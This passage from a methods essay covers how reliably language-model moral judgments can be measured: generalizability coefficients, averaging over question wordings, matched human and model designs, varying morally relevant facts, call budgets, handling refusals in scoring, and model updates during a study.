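The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of variance due to differences between dilemmas. Let D be the variance between dilemmas and F the dilemma-by-form variance, which is large when a new form moves some dilemmas up and others down. For the average of n forms:

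G = D / (D + F/n)

If D is 0.20 and F is 0.05, one form gives 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, and the average of four forms gives 0.20 / 0.2125, or 0.94. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same formula for models and raters, and treats 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups.

Huang's shares of 79% to 97% for his rating questions are values of G for a single form. By this formula, averaging four forms would raise the lowest from 0.79 to about 0.94. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without extended reasoning, at 42%, would need 13 forms to reach 0.90.

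G ignores level shifts. If one form lowers every rating by two points, the order of the dilemmas stays the same and so does G. A researcher interested in severity needs a second coefficient, Φ (phi), which also counts L, the variance in average severity between forms:

Φ = D / (D + (L + F)/n)

If L is 0.10 in the example, Φ is only 0.57 for one form and 0.84 for four. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) defines both coefficients for ratings averaged over models, prompt templates and formats.

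The choice of dilemmas also affects G. Adding murders and acts of kindness to a set of close calls increases D, so G rises even if the answers to the close calls are as unstable as before. The opposite happened in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, where the coefficient for safety calibration was only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, not because the raters disagreed unusually often.

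A high G for dilemmas doesn't show that a test can rank models either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* treats the model as the thing to measure and finds that some of the error comes from particular judges favouring particular models. Adding judges can reduce that error in a way that adding test items can't. Similarly, if one model leans towards "no" and another doesn't, asking both about more dilemmas in the same yes/no form won't make the comparison fair.

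### Which forms to average

The main objection to averaging is that "wrong", "should" and "blameworthy" express different judgments. One respondent might rate an accidental burn 2 for wrongness and 6 for blame, while another rates it 4 for both. Both average 4, although only the first distinguishes wrongness from blame. If such differences vary between stories, they also add to F, so a sensible distinction is counted as error in G.

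The terms can differ in meaning even when G is high. If the stories range from bad manners to killing, ratings of "wrong" and "blameworthy" will put most of them in a similar order, even though outcomes affect judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness.

The answer is to average over forms that mean the same and report the others separately:

| What changes | What to do |
|---|---|
| Option order, labels or direction of the scale | Average |
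| "Approve" and "oppose" | Average, but check the result with another pair of verbs |
| "Acceptable", "should" and "blameworthy" | Report separately |
| Whether "both are permissible" is an option | Report separately |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter rule, requiring prompt variants to measure the same thing and share an answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. MoralChoice breaks this rule by combining letters, repeated sentences and yes/no answers. Its templates may also differ in meaning, because a person can prefer one action but predict that they would take the other.

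Following the stricter rule would take little extra work here. Reversing the order within each template already cancels a preference for "A" or "yes", so a researcher could report one average per template and check whether the three averages agree.

Separate averages would also show how much the overall result depends on the weights. Suppose a model chooses an action 90% of the time with the A/B and Repeat templates but 30% of the time with Compare. Equal weights give an average of 70%. A researcher who thinks users mostly ask yes/no questions might give Compare a weight of 80%, which lowers the average to 42% and reverses the model's apparent preference. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst has to choose the weights, because nobody knows how often users ask in each way.

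### Who decides what means the same

Usually the researcher decides which question forms count as equivalent. Scherrer and colleagues treated their six forms as equivalent, and Huang did the same with "acceptable", "right" and "should". Logic can justify some of these decisions, such as treating a reversed scale as equivalent to the original, but not the claim that "should" means "acceptable".

STONIC, the study of values questionnaires and free text, used data to decide whether to combine different ways of asking. It required evidence of reliability, adequate coverage and agreement on the same items. According to Didenko and colleagues, the results didn't meet this standard, so STONIC reports a separate profile for each way of asking. The standard is a good safeguard against careless averaging, but two methods that ask the same thing can still disagree because one of them is unreliable.

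Data from people can help show whether two questions measure the same moral view, but comparing average answers isn't enough. People answer "forbid" and "not allow" questions differently, yet Holleman found that both measure the same attitude. In Cushman's study, judgments of wrongness and blame had similar overall averages but depended on different facts. A better test is to vary intention, outcome and legal status and see whether answers using each term depend on the same facts. Researchers can also show people their own conflicting answers and ask whether they want to change one. Someone who says "permissible" and then "no, she shouldn't" may defend both answers, whereas someone whose answer changed with the option order will probably call it a mistake.

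Human usage can't settle every case, because people differ in how they use judgment terms. It also shows only how people use them, and a model could consistently give "should" a stronger meaning than most people do and still be coherent by its own standard. For a chatbot that gives advice, human usage is still the better standard, because users will understand its answers in the ordinary sense.

### Giving people and models the same forms

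In a matched design, researchers assign people at random to question forms and give the models the same forms. They then test whether changing the form affects people and models differently. Suppose the ratings of Dana's act are:

| Respondent | "Permissible" | "Acceptable" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.8 | 5.1 | −0.7 |
| Model A | 6.3 | 5.6 | −0.7 |
| Model B | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.2 |

With "permissible" alone, model B appears to match people perfectly. Using both terms shows that model A is half a point more lenient than people under either one, while model B's ratings change much more than people's when the term changes. Subtracting the human change from the model's gives a difference that statisticians call an interaction, which is 0 for A and −1.5 for B.

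When a change in question form affects models and people differently, the interpretation depends on what changed. If only the order of the options changes, answers should ideally stay the same, so a model whose answers change less than people's gives better data. If the judgment term changes and the model's answers shift as people's do, that is some evidence that the model understands the words as people do. A model's answers can also change more because it is closer to undecided, so researchers should compare dilemmas on which people and models are about equally certain.

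The human data limit the precision of the comparison. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 and 100 people answer each form, the 95% margin of error for the human change is about ±0.5. That is small enough to detect model B's difference of 1.5 but not a difference of 0.3. Halving the margin takes 400 people per form.

Cheung and colleagues (2025) came close to this design when they gave people and models opposite versions of yes/no questions and found that the wording affected the models much more. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made the same kind of comparison but changed the vignette instead of the question. In one of its 30 scenarios, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the researchers changed "things for themselves" to "food for their children", the average human rating of how moral this was fell from 2.56 to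 −0.32, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 3.70 to 3.81. The two changes differ by 2.99 points, which is far too much to explain by the model rating everything higher than people do by a fixed amount.

The 2026 studies match some parts of the design. Sauter and Schirmer gave people and models the same vignettes, but people answered only the A/B form while models answered all six forms. Comparing people only with the models' A/B answers would remove that mismatch. Choi and colleagues had people judge dilemmas with two options in one experiment and four in another, but the two experiments had only 31 participants in total. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* separates judgments of what is right, predictions of what people would do, and models' own decisions, but has no human answers for its scenarios. None of these studies randomly assigns several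 judgment terms to people and gives the same terms to models.

### Changing the facts as well as the wording

A model that calls every act wrong is consistent across question forms, but it hasn't shown any moral understanding. Haas and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, address this problem in a 2026 article in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where co-author Joshua May is a philosopher, describes their recommendations. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of morally relevant considerations.

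Haas and colleagues recommend giving a model the same scenarios in different wordings and prompt formats. They also recommend varying both details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually bad but may be fine when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The scenarios should be new, because models may have seen familiar ones and their standard answers in training. They also suggest that culture-specific evaluations may be necessary, since moral norms vary between societies.

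For Dana's dilemma, a researcher could swap the option labels, change the colour of the trolley and replace the five workers with five empty crates. Only the last change should affect the answer. The advice about wording is harder to apply because it doesn't specify which wordings should get the same answer. A model that gives different answers when asked what is "permissible" and what someone "should" do may be brittle, or may be making a distinction many people also make.

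*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that reliability has to come first, because researchers can't test whether a new scenario affects moral preferences if those preferences change with the parentheses around a label. But a study can test reliability and the effect of a scenario together by using several forms of the question with each version of the story. If replacing the workers with crates changes the average by the same amount under every form, the researcher has good evidence about the effect of that replacement, even though each form is biased. The difficult case is when the effect of changing the story depends on the form.

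Changing the facts shows which ones affect a model's answers, but not whether the model reaches those answers for good reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar therefore urge researchers to assess the quality and consistency of a model's reasoning as well as its verdicts.

### Cost, refusals and changing models

Each additional form requires another set of calls. MoralChoice required 687 × 6 × 5 + 680 × 6 × 10 = 61,410 answers per model, or about 1.7 million for all 28. Huang used 1.35 million calls on only 20 dilemmas. His design measures the effects of form in much more detail, but MoralChoice gives better evidence about a wide range of situations. As Huang points out, more calls make the estimates for his dilemmas more precise but don't show that the results hold for other dilemmas.

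When the budget is limited, new forms are usually a better use of it than repeats. Keep D at 0.20 and F at 0.05, and suppose random noise adds a variance of 0.04 to each answer. With eight calls per dilemma:

| Design | G |
|---|---|
| One form, eight repeats | 0.78 |
| Four forms, two repeats | 0.92 |
| Eight forms, one run each | 0.95 |

Every row uses the same number of calls, so the noise in the average stays the same and only the effect of form shrinks. Didenko and colleagues cite a small real example from Wang and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as a judge. Spreading the same number of calls over different option orders instead of repeats raised agreement from 60.9% to 62.5%. The middle design in the table may still be the best choice, because its repeats let the researcher measure the noise.

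Refusals can distort an average. MoralChoice told models not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot", excluded invalid answers, and recorded a likelihood of 0.5 if a form produced no valid answer. A model that refused under three forms and always chose the first action under the other three would therefore score 0.75, which looks like a moderate preference. The rule affected few models in the clear scenarios, where most gave invalid answers less than 1% of the time, but it could matter for a model that often refuses. Excluding every refusal can also distort the average, because a model that refuses all yes/no questions would be scored only on the other forms.

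Reporting refusals separately and calculating a range is safer. Suppose that in 60 responses a model chooses the first action 36 times, chooses the second 12 times and refuses 12 times. The first action gets 75% of the valid answers, but its share could have been anywhere from 60% to 80% if the model had answered every time. Abstentions need their own category, as in Huang's study of free text, because "Both courses are permissible" expresses a moral view, while "I can't help with that" usually doesn't.

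Companies can change a model while a study is running. Scherrer and colleagues queried the commercial models between 9 May and 9 June 2023 and recorded the time of each answer, and Huang treats the date as part of what he measured. Dates help other researchers interpret the results, but they don't separate the effect of a question's form from the effect of a model update. If all the "wrong" questions run in May and all the "blameworthy" ones in June, an update could look like an effect of the judgment term. Running the forms in random order spreads an update's effect across them, and repeating a fixed set of prompts at the beginning and end can detect it. With a downloadable model, researchers can keep the same version throughout.
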